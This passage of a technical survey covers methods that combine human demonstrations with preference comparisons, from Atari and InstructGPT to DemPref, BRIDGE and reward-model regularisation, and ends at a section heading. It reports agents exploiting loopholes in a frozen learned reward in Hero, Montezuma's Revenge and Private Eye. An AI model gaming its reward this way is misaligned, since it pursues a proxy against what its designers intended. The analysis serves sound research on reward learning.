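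In Private Eye, adding comparisons made the agent much worse. Imitation alone already did well at this game, and even agents trained on the real score struggle to beat it. Points are rare, so most pairs of clips contained none, and the rater marked them as equal. A reward model trained on such pairs learns little about what the expert was doing, and the agent then follows the reward this model predicts.

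Automatic labels repaired most of this damage, raising the score to 52,000, above the 42,500 that the algorithm reached with the real score. The demonstrations were the same as before, but now they were used to train the reward model as well as the policy. The labels also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge but hurt in Breakout, where the best strategy is to knock a tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball behind it. The expert never did this, so the labels rewarded a mediocre way of playing. They made no significant difference in the other games.

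Ibarz and colleagues give different counts of the games in which the combination beat imitation. In the abstract, they report seven out of nine. In the results section, they name Private Eye as the only exception, which makes eight, and add that the advantage held in every condition in six games. In the discussion, they give seven for about 1,000 comparisons. These figures are compatible if the eight includes wins at any schedule and the seven includes only wins at the smallest. Six is the safest figure to quote because it doesn't depend on choosing the schedule after seeing the results.

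Human raters usually did about as well as the program, but they did worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They made mistakes in 5 to 10% of their comparisons, and some tried to teach by a standard other than the score. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which did not lower the score, and the agent became passive. The results in the table came from a rater whose judgement matched the test exactly, so they are a favourable estimate of what people could achieve.

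### InstructGPT

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, a set of general-purpose language models, in the same order but with a cleaner separation between the stages. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked answers. Supervised fine-tuning used 12,725 prompts with written answers. The reward model used 33,207 prompts, each with four to nine answers ranked by quality. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the total is between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Reinforcement learning then used 31,144 prompts with no human labels.

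In the main comparison, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest model trained on demonstrations alone, which had 175 billion parameters, 73.4% of the time (± 2 points). A separate group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences, so the model had not merely learned its own trainers' tastes. Mixing pretraining text into stage two made little difference to the ratings.

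This is good evidence that preference training improves a model that has already learned from demonstrations. It is weaker evidence for the two-stage order, because Ouyang and colleagues didn't report a model that skipped the demonstrations. They also didn't spend the same effort on more written answers, so some of the 73.4% may reflect the extra data and labour rather than any advantage of comparisons.

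Ouyang and colleagues trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs, or full passes through the data. The loss on unseen demonstrations rose after the first epoch, a usual sign of overfitting, but further epochs still improved the reward model's scores and human ratings. These measurements describe the model at the end of stage one, and later researchers found that a model that does better than another at that point can do worse after stage two.

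### How many demonstrations before preference training

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how to divide a fixed number of training examples between the two stages. Stage two used preferences, through DPO and a related method, KTO. The study included more than 1,000 training runs on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics, mainly with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

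With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more examples, the best share of preferences grew, often to three quarters. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

Leaving out demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. Giving them less than 10% of the budget improved performance by 15 to 20% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To find out why, the team read 50 answers from each of several models. The base model often gave only a final answer, even when the prompt asked for steps, so learning to show its working required a large departure from DPO's reference policy. After a few demonstrations, the reference policy normally showed its working, and preference training could then improve it. Lowering $\beta$, which weakens the penalty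 for departing from the reference policy, also helped a little, which is consistent with this explanation.

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, suggest that the exact split of the budget matters less than this might imply. They tested DPO on preferences, and GRPO with checkable rewards or reward models, on models of up to 14 billion parameters. With DPO, the splits that kept at least 90% of a task's best score covered 55 to 75% of the possible range in most tasks. GRPO gave noisier results with the same pattern.

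However, the tolerance is generous. If the best split scores 80% on a test, one that scores 72% still counts as near-optimal, though few developers would call those equal. The training data also came from the same tasks as the tests. Developers with similar aims may still find it useful to try five splits on a small model and take the middle of the good range. In the team's runs, this choice stayed within 5% of the larger model's best score 94.3% of the time.

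### How long before checkable rewards

Most recent work on the number of passes through the demonstrations uses checkable rewards in stage two. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on worked mathematics solutions and then applied GRPO. Training for eight epochs instead of two on the same examples raised the score after stage one but visibly lowered it after stage two. For a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the stage-one score improved up to four epochs, while the final score stopped improving after two. Qwen3 models had worse final results with more fine-tuning.

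Scores after stage one explained only 43% of the variation in final scores for one Llama model. The chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct was a better predictor. Ranking the Llama models by this measure correlated 0.95 with their final ranking, compared with 0.75 for ordinary accuracy. Because GRPO needs some correct answers to reinforce, a model that makes varied attempts has more to gain than one that repeats the same good-looking solution.

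Several other studies agree that demonstration training can go on too long:

- *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained agents to navigate screens. Of models with one to five epochs of demonstrations, the one with a single epoch started reinforcement learning with a lower reward and finished with the highest.
- *SignalReasoner* (2026), on mathematics for wireless signals, reports worse final accuracy from the last stage-one checkpoint than from an earlier one, and attributes this to loss of variety in the model's answers.
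- *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) found that overtrained models were too confident about each token and gained less from reinforcement learning.
- *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) used general conversation data for stage one. More than 20 training steps substantially reduced the later gains, and skipping stage one gave the best result.

Stopping the first stage too early also hurts performance. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) started reinforcement learning from four checkpoints of one stage-one run. The checkpoint at 1,000 steps gave poor results, the one at 2,000 gave much better results, and the one at 3,000 gave the best. Even a model that fitted its demonstrations very closely still learned well. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) recommends switching when the loss on unseen demonstrations levels off. Letting that loss rise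 by less than 10% did no harm with some datasets, but severe overfitting did.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because demonstrations are most useful for skills the model lacks. A model that already has those skills loses variety and gains little. The review *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the first stage essential when a model is unfamiliar with the task or rarely produces good answers. According to *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), several epochs can help when demonstrations are the only training, but an early checkpoint may be better before reinforcement learning.

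Developers can't assume that the same stopping point suits training on human preferences. A rater can prefer one of two wrong answers even when both earn the same checkable reward, so preference training can make progress where GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Standard DPO also needs less variety in the model's answers because it trains on fixed data. Kang and colleagues did not test DPO. Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of stage two, but they varied the number of demonstrations rather than the number of epochs.

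### Why it works

The success of the two-stage order has three plausible explanations, and the experiments support them to different degrees.

One reason is that demonstrations give later training a better start. A policy trained on them already has good coverage, meaning that it readily produces the behaviours that matter, so later training only has to make the best of them more common. The clearest evidence comes from Raghavendra and colleagues. Their preference pairs came from fixed datasets, so the demonstrations could change the model and its reference policy but couldn't make the pairs more informative. A small number of demonstrations still made a large difference. A better start also explains why the Atari gains levelled off with so little expert play, since the agent needed only to reach the interesting parts of the game.

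Demonstrations may also give raters better behaviours to compare. Consistent with this, Ibarz and colleagues found that extra comparisons helped in Hero only when demonstrations were also used. The four games that gained most from demonstrations were also the ones where extra comparisons raised the score.

But the Atari design can't separate the effect of better comparisons from the effect of a better start, because the same policy explored the game and supplied the clips. A test would need to train two agents from the same starting point, one with comparisons of skilled play and the other with comparisons of clumsy play. In their closest experiment, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent found loopholes that earned a high learned reward but a low real score. Good comparisons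 of an earlier agent's play were therefore not enough, and raters had to keep judging the current agent's play.

The Atari results give only limited support to the remaining explanation, that preferences correct the demonstrators' errors. The combined system finished above the expert's average only in Breakout, Enduro and Pong. Comparisons alone did as well or better in all three, so the demonstrations did not help the system surpass the expert. In the other six games, the system finished below the expert's average, so where it beat imitation, it was making up for poor copying rather than improving on the expert.

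InstructGPT leaves the same question open. Raters preferred it to a model that had learned from the contractors' answers, but that comparison didn't include the answers themselves. The preference feedback could have corrected the contractors' mistakes or the model's errors in imitating good answers.

In at least one setting, reinforcement learning mainly recovered skill that models had lost during demonstration training. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, taught models a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in a test of whether the skill carried over to new rules. During stage one, accuracy under the new rules peaked early and then fell, while accuracy under the old rules kept rising. Stage two, which used PPO with checkable rewards, recovered part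 of the lost skill, but only when it started from checkpoints that solved roughly 40 to 80% of problems under the old rules. Even then, accuracy under the new rules rarely exceeded its early peak.

The demonstrations in this game were correct, but many hands have several solutions, and supervised fine-tuning lowers the probability of any solution the demonstrator didn't write. A checkable reward credits all of them. Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern in a broader test of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its average score on tasks unlike the training data fell from 55.3 to 51.1 during stage one, then rose to 54.6 after reinforcement learning.

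## Demonstrations as a prior over rewards or policies

Training in two stages does not have to lose information. Suppose a learner uses Bayes' rule to assign a probability to every candidate reward from the demonstrations, then to update those probabilities as comparisons arrive. It ends up with the same probabilities as a learner that uses both kinds of feedback at once. A two-stage method can lose information when it carries only part of the first stage's result into the second.

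### When the order makes no difference

Suppose the tea-carrying robot starts with three equally likely candidate rewards. The rug reward penalises treading on the rug, the dog reward penalises passing near the dog's bed, and the wall reward penalises straying from the wall. A person then demonstrates a route that has probability 0.6 under the rug reward, 0.3 under the dog reward and 0.1 under the wall reward.

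Next, the person compares two new routes and prefers the one that clips a corner of the rug to the one that passes the dog's bed. This answer has a probability of 0.2 under the rug reward and 0.8 under the dog reward. It also has a probability of 0.8 under the wall reward, because the preferred route runs closer to the wall. Bayes' rule combines the evidence by multiplication:

$$P(r \mid \text{demonstration}, \text{comparison}) \propto P(\text{demonstration} \mid r)\; P(\text{comparison} \mid r)\; P(r)$$

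The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel. The products of the other two terms are 0.12, 0.24 and 0.08, and dividing each by their sum gives the final probabilities. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the robot could have started with the comparison instead.

| Reward | Demonstration only | Comparison only | Both, in either order | Best guess kept after the demonstration, then comparison |
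|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Wall | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0 |

The comparison alone leaves the dog and wall rewards tied. The demonstration breaks the tie, because the route was three times as probable under the dog reward as under the wall reward. But a robot that kept only its best guess after the demonstration would have chosen the rug reward and given the other two a probability of zero, which no later comparison could have raised.

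Fine-tuning a neural network is less rigid than this. The network starts stage two with one set of weights, but training can change them, so a reward model that began with the rug reward could still move to one of the others. But the dog and wall rewards fit the comparison equally well, and the comparison loss contains nothing from the demonstration to favour the dog reward. The starting weights and the path training takes therefore determine which of the two the network reaches.

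Multiplying the two probabilities also requires conditional independence, meaning that once the reward is fixed, the demonstration provides no further information about how the person will answer. A person who misremembers where the dog's bed is could make the same mistake in both the demonstration and the comparison, and the product would then count one mistake as two pieces of evidence. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) uses the same product with an added term for corrections, in which a person pushes a robot arm while it moves.

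### DemPref: a prior over rewards

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced DemPref, a robot-learning method that carries a whole distribution over rewards from one stage to the next. Bıyık and colleagues extended it with a better way of choosing questions and a theorem about their order.

The reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(\xi) = \omega \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi(\xi)$ lists the features of trajectory $\xi$ and $\omega$ contains their weights. For a simulated Fetch robot arm reaching towards a goal, the features are the gripper's average distance from the goal, its height above the table and its distance from an obstacle. The weight vector has a length of at most 1, and every such vector is equally likely at first. The demonstrations $\xi^D$ then produce the belief

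$$b^0(\omega) \propto \exp\Big(\beta^D\, \omega \cdot \sum_{\xi^D} \Phi(\xi^D)\Big)\, P(\omega)$$

The coefficient $\beta^D$ sets how strongly the demonstrations influence the learner's belief. Most of the experiments use 0.02, which keeps that belief fairly broad. If the summed feature vector has norm 50, the weights that fit the demonstrations best are only about seven times as probable as the opposite weights.

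This formula simplifies the maximum-entropy model by leaving out its sum over all possible trajectories, which changes with $\omega$ but is hard to compute. Without the sum, DemPref gives weight to a feature that is high on every possible trajectory as if the demonstrator had chosen it, unless the developer adjusts the features. For example, a gripper is always some distance above the table, so its height can gain weight even when the person keeps it as low as possible.

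In stage two, the robot shows the person two trajectories, and each answer multiplies the belief by the Bradley–Terry probability of that answer. The robot also chooses what to ask. Palan and colleagues used volume removal, a rule that favours questions whose answers the robot cannot predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule has a serious flaw: two identical trajectories count as a perfect question, because either answer is equally likely. They replace it with information gain:

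$$I(\omega; q) = H(q \mid Q, b) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim b}\big[H(q \mid Q, \omega)\big]$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $q$ is the answer, $b$ is the current belief and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the part of that uncertainty that comes from the person's difficulty in choosing. A question that compares identical trajectories scores zero. In user studies with two simulated tasks and a real Fetch arm, participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier to answer.

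In the tea example, with its three rewards, a demonstration can help the robot choose a more informative question. Suppose the robot can ask a rug question, which gets a particular answer with probability 0.2 under the rug reward and 0.8 under the other two, or a wall question, which singles out the wall reward in the same way. Before the demonstration, each question would provide about 0.25 bits of information, so the robot has no reason to prefer one. After it, the rug question provides 0.27 bits and the wall question only 0.10, because the robot already considers the wall reward unlikely.

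DemPref can also subtract a penalty for the person's time from each question's value, and it stops asking when no question's value exceeds its penalty. With a penalty of 0.2 bits, the robot would still ask the rug question but not the wall question.

### The theorem that demonstrations should come first

Bıyık and colleagues formalize this intuition by proving that collecting demonstrations before questions gives at least as much information about the reward as collecting them afterwards. The order can matter because it changes which questions the robot asks. For a fixed set of answers, Bayes' rule gives the same result in any order.

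The proof splits the total information into what the demonstrations provide and what the answers add. The demonstrations provide the same amount whether they come before or after the questions. But when they come first, the robot can use the resulting belief to choose its questions, and the best questions it can choose this way are at least as good as any it could choose without that belief.

The argument assumes that demonstrators follow the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its reward, and that demonstrations don't depend on the questions. The second assumption excludes a person who watches the robot's proposals, notices that it misunderstands the rug and then demonstrates how to go round it. Such a late demonstration could be more useful than an early one.

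The theorem also doesn't fully cover the algorithm. The proof is sound for a single question, because DemPref picks the most informative question given its current belief. But picking the best next question each time need not produce the best series. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that information gain lacks adaptive submodularity, the property that would guarantee a nearly optimal series. The inequality holds if the robot plans all its questions optimally, but planning that far ahead is computationally infeasible in general.

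Their experiments suggest that the order has only a small effect. In four simulated tasks, with 100 randomly chosen rewards each, they compared giving one demonstration before 15 questions with giving it afterwards. Putting the demonstration first gave slightly but consistently more accurate weights. Leaving it out was much worse, especially after only a few questions. The team used a single demonstration because the order would have mattered very little with several, so the test conditions favoured finding a difference.

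### What DemPref achieved

In earlier simulations by Palan and colleagues, DemPref with one demonstration and 10 questions reached an accuracy that took 30 questions without a demonstration in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing task and 20 with the simulated Fetch arm. They measured accuracy by the cosine similarity between the learned and true weights, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Each condition had only eight runs, and the simulated person answered according to the Bradley–Terry model that DemPref assumes.

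More demonstrations did not always help. Three were better than one for the lunar lander and in the early stages of driving, but worse for the Fetch arm. Palan and colleagues attribute this to poorer demonstrations in the arm task, which concentrated the learner's belief further from the true weights. If $\beta^D$ overstates the quality of the demonstrations, each additional one makes the learner more confident in the wrong reward, and the answers to later preference questions have to correct that error.

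One remedy is to let the person judge the demonstration. Palan and colleagues tried this in a variant called iterated correction. The demonstration still shapes the initial belief, but the first question also shows it alongside two new trajectories. The person ranks all three, and the top-ranked one takes the demonstration's place in the next question. This improved learning most when the demonstration was poor. In the lunar-landing task, the variant reached in 10 questions an accuracy that ordinary DemPref reached in about 20 with a poor demonstration and about 15 with a good one.

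Palan and colleagues also had 15 people train a real Fetch arm to move its gripper close to a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. Each participant trained the arm once with five demonstrations and Bayesian IRL, and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 questions. Reinforcement learning then trained a policy on each learned reward, and participants watched the policies run in a slightly different layout.

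Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better and preferred DemPref for future training (p = 0.0201 for both). They did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). Many had trouble steering the arm from a keyboard, and several complained that DemPref took about 45 seconds to generate each question.

Many of the IRL robots didn't reach for the goal. They had learned to avoid the obstacle too strongly, and in one test layout it stood closer to the robot than it had in training. The comparisons seem to have helped correct the relative weights of the features, which the demonstrations had left uncertain. The study had no condition with comparisons alone, so the only evidence of how much the single demonstration contributed comes from the simulations.

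### What the candidate rewards leave out

DemPref can keep a full distribution over reward weights because it has only a few to learn. The reward must be a weighted sum of features that someone chooses in advance. If the person cares about something those features don't capture, no weight vector describes their reward. Updating then concentrates the distribution on whichever wrong reward best fits the person's answers.

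Mehta and Losey tested this with 500 simulated users who each gave one demonstration and then answered 10 comparison questions. When DemPref lacked one of the three relevant features, it became less accurate as it received more answers. The answers were still informative, but DemPref could fit them only by adjusting the weights of the two features it had.

In the tea example, the person may mainly want the robot to hold the cup level. None of the three candidate rewards includes this, so the robot will become confident in one of them whatever the order. Mehta and Losey avoid the problem by training neural networks on all the feedback together. This removes the need for hand-chosen features but makes a full distribution over rewards impractical to compute.

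### BRIDGE: a set of plausible policies

Demonstrations can also narrow the range of policies without first inferring a reward. The BRIDGE algorithm in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) defines a region of policies centred on the cloned policy, then uses comparisons in stage two to search inside that region.

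BRIDGE first trains a policy $\pi^{\mathrm{BC}}$ by behavioural cloning and estimates from the same recordings how actions change the state. It then measures how far other policies are from the clone by the trajectories they would produce. The measure is the Hellinger distance, whose square is

$$d_H^2(P, Q) = 1 - \sum_{\tau} \sqrt{P(\tau)\,Q(\tau)}$$

where $P(\tau)$ and $Q(\tau)$ are the probabilities of trajectory $\tau$ under the two policies. The distance is 0 if the policies produce the same trajectories equally often, and 1 if they have no trajectory in common. If one policy goes left round the rug 90% of the time and right 10% of the time, and another splits 60 to 40, the distance is about 0.26.

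BRIDGE keeps every policy within a certain radius of the clone. With $n$ demonstrations of $L$ steps each, the radius that the theory prescribes is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n}}\left(1 + \sqrt{L\Big(1 + \frac{2\alpha}{\gamma_{\min}\sqrt{n}}\Big)}\right)$$

The constant $\alpha$ allows for error in the cloned policy, and $\beta$ for error in the model of the environment. Both grow with the number of states and actions. The quantity $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero probability with which the demonstrator visits any state-action pair. Rarely visited pairs are hard to learn about, so a small $\gamma_{\min}$ enlarges the radius. Apart from a slowly growing logarithm inside $\beta$, the radius shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many demonstrations roughly halve it.

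Stage two searches only inside this region, or ball. BRIDGE assumes that the person scores a trajectory by a weighted sum of known features and compares trajectories according to the Bradley–Terry model. In each round, it picks the two policies whose comparison would resolve the most uncertainty, shows the person a trajectory from each, and updates its estimate of the weights. It also discards any policy that scores below another even after allowing for uncertainty.

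This is cruder than Bayes' rule, since a policy is either inside the ball or outside it, but it can still prevent the mistake of the robot that kept only its best guess. Suppose that robot had instead kept the smallest set of rewards with at least 85% of the probability and treated them as equally likely. It would have kept the rug and dog rewards, and the comparison would then have given the dog reward a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.67 under Bayes' rule on those two rewards. The robot would have been overconfident but would have chosen the right reward. The KL penalty is more gradual than the ball, because it can be read as a prior that favours policies close to the reference policy without excluding the rest.

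### How demonstrations reduce regret

Macuglia and colleagues measure the cost of learning by regret. In each round, this is the score of the best policy minus the average score of the two policies that the robot tried. After $T$ rounds, the total is at most

$$\tilde{\mathcal{O}}\left(\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\log\Big(1 + \frac{T}{n}\Big)} + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}\right)$$

The symbol $\tilde{\mathcal{O}}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors, so only changes in the expression are meaningful. With 200 rounds and $\gamma_{\min} = 0.05$, the expression falls from 36 to about 6 as the number of demonstrations rises from 20 to 2,000. It falls because policies in a smaller ball have more similar average features, so a poor choice inside the ball loses less reward and the robot has fewer differences to learn about.

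If $T$ stays fixed and $n$ grows without limit, the bound falls to zero. This result assumes that the demonstrator already follows the best policy, so with enough demonstrations the clone would be optimal and comparisons could not improve it. The theorem therefore explains how demonstrations can reduce the number of comparisons that preference learning needs, but not how preferences can make a policy better than the demonstrator's.

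When the demonstrator is not optimal, the guarantee can fail. Suppose a driver habitually merges faster than they want an autonomous car to. More recordings shrink the ball around the driver's habit, and eventually the ball may exclude the gentler policy they would prefer. If it does, the car can no longer try that policy, so the driver cannot choose it.

### Testing BRIDGE

Macuglia and colleagues tested BRIDGE on two small problems (a five-state environment called StarMDP and a four-by-four grid) and two simulated robots (an arm and a four-legged walker). The number of demonstrations ranged from two in StarMDP to 30 for the walker. In all four, BRIDGE had lower cumulative regret than cloning alone or preference learning without demonstrations.

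These tests mostly match the theory's assumptions. The demonstrators were optimal policies or well-trained agents, and a program generated the preferences from the true reward. The tests therefore show that narrowing the search helps when the demonstrator is good, but they don't show what happens with people who make systematic mistakes.

For the two robots, BRIDGE also departed from the algorithm that the theorem covers. Continuous movement allows infinitely many policies, so BRIDGE created candidates by adding small or large amounts of noise to the clone's weights, then filtered them by the difference in average features instead of the Hellinger distance. Stage two chose the best policy from a fixed set instead of training a new one as the usual pipeline does.

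The radius given by the theoretical formula can also be too large to be useful. For the four-by-four grid, with five actions, ten steps and 1,000 demonstrations, it is above 30 at 95% confidence. A Hellinger distance cannot exceed 1, so a ball of that size would exclude nothing. Yet in one test on the grid, 1,000 clean demonstrations cut the candidates to 8% of their original number, so the radius used must have been far smaller. In tests with the simulated arm, too large a radius gave little benefit, while too small a radius excluded the best policies and caused lasting regret. A developer who has to tune the radius no longer has the theorem's guarantee that the best policy is inside the ball.

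The grid test also varied the quality of the demonstrations by replacing some actions with random ones. With 1,000 demonstrations, 66% of the candidates remained when 10% of actions were replaced, and 95% remained when 20% were replaced. Random errors left the search wide, which is safe but wasteful. BRIDGE could not distinguish a consistent error, like the driver's fast merging, from a clean demonstration of a different policy, so it would narrow the search around the wrong policy.

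### Where the information is lost

Like the standard pipeline, DemPref and BRIDGE use demonstrations first and comparisons second, but they don't reduce the demonstrations to a single answer before the comparisons arrive. That reduction caused the loss in the tea example. The standard pipeline does something similar when it passes on one set of network weights, which don't record how strongly the demonstrations supported each alternative.

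*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows how this affects a cloned policy. Suppose four moves are possible at the edge of the rug, and in the ten recordings that reach it, the demonstrator turns left nine times and right once. The clone then turns left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and never moves forward or back. This is the most probable policy for the demonstrator if every policy was equally likely beforehand, but ten recordings can't rule out that the demonstrator sometimes moves forward.

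An average over all plausible demonstrators gives

$$\pi^{\mathrm{post}}(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a) + 1}{N(s) + A}$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of recordings that reach state $s$, $N(s,a)$ is the number that then take action $a$, and $A$ is the number of possible actions. The probabilities become 0.71 for left, 0.14 for right and 0.07 for each of the other moves. With 1,000 recordings in the same proportions, the unseen moves would have a probability of only 0.001 each. The average is still a single policy, but its spread now reflects how much the demonstrations left uncertain.

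Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the difference can matter however long stage two lasts. They construct a problem in which, with too few recordings, the clone has at least a 50% chance of omitting an action it needs to match the demonstrator. If stage two trains only on the clone's own attempts, it can never learn that action's value. Mixing some of the averaged policy into the clone avoids this and preserves the guarantee on performance before stage two, up to a constant factor. Their result also covers imperfect demonstrators, which the theorem for BRIDGE does not.

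Adding the same amount of random movement everywhere would also restore the missing actions, but it would disturb the robot even where the recordings show clearly what to do. The averaged policy adds variety mainly where recordings are scarce and the clone's choice was little better than a guess.

For real robots, the team estimated this uncertainty by training several networks on resampled versions of the demonstrations and measuring how much their predictions disagreed. They then added noise to the recorded actions, with more noise where the networks disagreed more. In stage one, they still trained the policy with ordinary supervised learning, but on these noisy actions.

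On three simulated manipulation tasks, the team let each policy make 1,000 attempts and learned from them which actions tended to succeed. At test time, the robot sampled several actions and took the one with the highest predicted value. Success rates rose from 59% with ordinary cloning to 74% on lifting, from 70% to 75% on moving a can, and from 45% to 52% on fitting a square part. But on the can task, a policy with the same amount of noise everywhere reached 78%, so targeting the noise was not always better.

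The second stage of these experiments used success or failure as the reward instead of human comparisons. The results support the claim that a single best estimate can limit later learning, but they do not measure how much evidence about people's preferences such an estimate loses.

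## How a reward model loses or never receives what the demonstrations show

A learned reward can lose the information in the demonstrations or never receive it. In the reward form of the pipeline, inverse reinforcement learning stores this information in a reward model, and later training on comparisons can remove it. In the policy form, developers fit the reward model to comparisons alone, so the demonstrations never enter its training loss. Brown and colleagues suspect that strong regularisation makes a reward model more likely to lose this information, but they argue for this without testing it. A reward with two weights is enough to show when they would be right.

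### How weight decay can erase a demonstrated preference

Suppose the robot carrying the tea has the reward $R = w_1 u + w_2 s$, where $u$ measures how upright the cup is and $s$ measures speed. The demonstrators keep the cup level even when tilting it would let them turn faster, and inverse reinforcement learning sets $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$. In stage two, raters compare clips of the robot's own behaviour. The robot has already learned to keep the cup upright, so $u$ is the same in every clip.

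Each comparison then changes the first weight as follows:

$$w_1 \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,w_1 + \eta\,\sigma(R_l - R_w)\,(u_w - u_l)$$

The subscripts mark the winning and losing clips, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The factor $1-\lambda$ applies weight decay, a common safeguard against overfitting that shrinks every weight at each step. Because $u_w = u_l$, the comparison doesn't change $w_1$, and only the decay affects it. With $\lambda = 0.001$, $w_1$ falls from 2 to $2 \times 0.999^{2000} \approx 0.27$ after 2,000 steps. The clips differ in speed, so the comparisons keep $w_2$ near 1.

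Suppose tilting the cup reduces uprightness by one unit and increases speed by half a unit. Before stage two, the tilt changes the reward by $-2 + 0.5 = -1.5$. Afterwards, it changes the reward by $-0.27 + 0.5 = 0.23$, so reinforcement learning will teach the robot to tilt the cup. The sign flips after about 1,390 steps. The change does not show up in the comparison loss, even on held-out comparisons, because the cup is upright in those clips too.

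Without decay, $w_1$ stays at 2, but the preference can still disappear if $w_2$ grows. When raters always choose the faster clip, a larger $w_2$ always lowers the loss, and once $w_2$ passes 4, the tilt increases the reward even though $w_1$ hasn't changed. At a learning rate of 0.01, with clips one unit apart in speed, this takes about 5,500 steps. Decay would have restrained the growth of $w_2$, so switching it off keeps $w_1$ from shrinking but can let $w_2$ grow large enough to outweigh it.

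A better choice here is to shrink each weight towards its stage-one value instead of towards zero. The decay then leaves $w_1$ at 2 and pulls $w_2$ back towards 1. In Bayesian terms, ordinary decay acts like a prior centred on zero, while this version centres the prior on the weights learned from the demonstrations. But it protects every weight equally, including those that the demonstrations barely determined and those that reflect the demonstrators' bad habits.

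The shrinkage in this example is also much stronger than usual. AdamW, the optimiser that Brown and colleagues used, multiplies the decay coefficient by the learning rate. With the default settings in PyTorch, a common software library, the shrinkage is 0.00001 a step. At that rate, $w_1$ would still be 1.96 after 2,000 steps, and the tilt would not increase the reward until about step 139,000.

The older Adam optimiser is riskier when developers add the weight penalty to the loss. Adam divides each gradient by its recent size. Because the penalty supplies the only gradient on $w_1$, this division cancels the penalty's coefficient, and $w_1$ at first falls by roughly the full learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of 0.001, $w_1$ would halve in roughly 1,200 steps, even with a very small penalty.

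### Other regularisers

Some developers keep the reward model's scores close to zero by adding a penalty to the loss, commonly a multiple of $(R_w + R_l)^2$. The comparison loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so lowering both equally does not change it. If the average clip has an uprightness of 1 and a speed of 0.5, and $w_2$ remains 1, the penalty is lowest on average at $w_1 = -0.5$. The robot would then get a higher reward for tilting the cup, even if it moved no faster.

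A constant term in the reward model absorbs part of this shift. Uprightness is always 1 in these clips, so gradient descent changes the constant and $w_1$ by the same amount. Together they must fall by 2.5, which leaves $w_1$ at 0.75, and the tilt still lowers the score by 0.25. A penalty on the difference between scores would be safer because it restrains $w_2$ without affecting $w_1$.

Input noise adds small random disturbances to the observations to keep the network from fitting accidental details. It also makes equally upright cups appear slightly different in ways unrelated to which clip won, so training lowers the weight on uprightness. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.01 and clips one unit apart in speed, $w_1$ falls to about 1.85 after 2,000 steps.

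The table shows these cases, assuming the comparisons hold $w_2$ at 1. The output-penalty rows give the values at which the penalty settles, and the other rows give the values after 2,000 steps.

| Regulariser | Final $w_1$ | Change in reward from the tilt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | −1.50 |
| Decay towards zero, 0.001 a step | 0.27 | +0.23 |
| Decay towards the stage-one weights | 2.00 | −1.50 |
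| Output penalty, no constant term | −0.50 | +1.00 |
| Output penalty, with a constant term | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Input noise | 1.85 | −1.35 |

Early stopping protects the demonstrated preference by limiting the number of updates. In the main example, stopping before step 1,390 would have kept the tilt unprofitable. But developers usually decide when to stop from the loss on held-out comparisons, which does not depend on $w_1$ here. Brown and colleagues note that a reward model separates demonstrations from the agent's behaviour quickly, whereas comparisons may need more passes. A developer who runs stage two for longer for this reason allows more decay.

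The same problem arises when setting the regulariser's strength. Christiano and colleagues adjusted their weight penalty to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. This is a sensible way to prevent overfitting to comparisons, and their reward model had not been trained on demonstrations. In stage two of a pipeline with demonstrations, the same rule could strengthen the penalty and erase what the model learned from them, and neither loss would show it.

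Reward normalisation rescales the scores to a fixed average and spread. This multiplies both weights by the same factor, so it neither erases nor restores the preference, and a tilt that lowered the reward before normalisation still lowers it afterwards. The factor can matter when the policy's objective includes a term outside the reward model, such as a KL penalty.

### Forgetting through shared features

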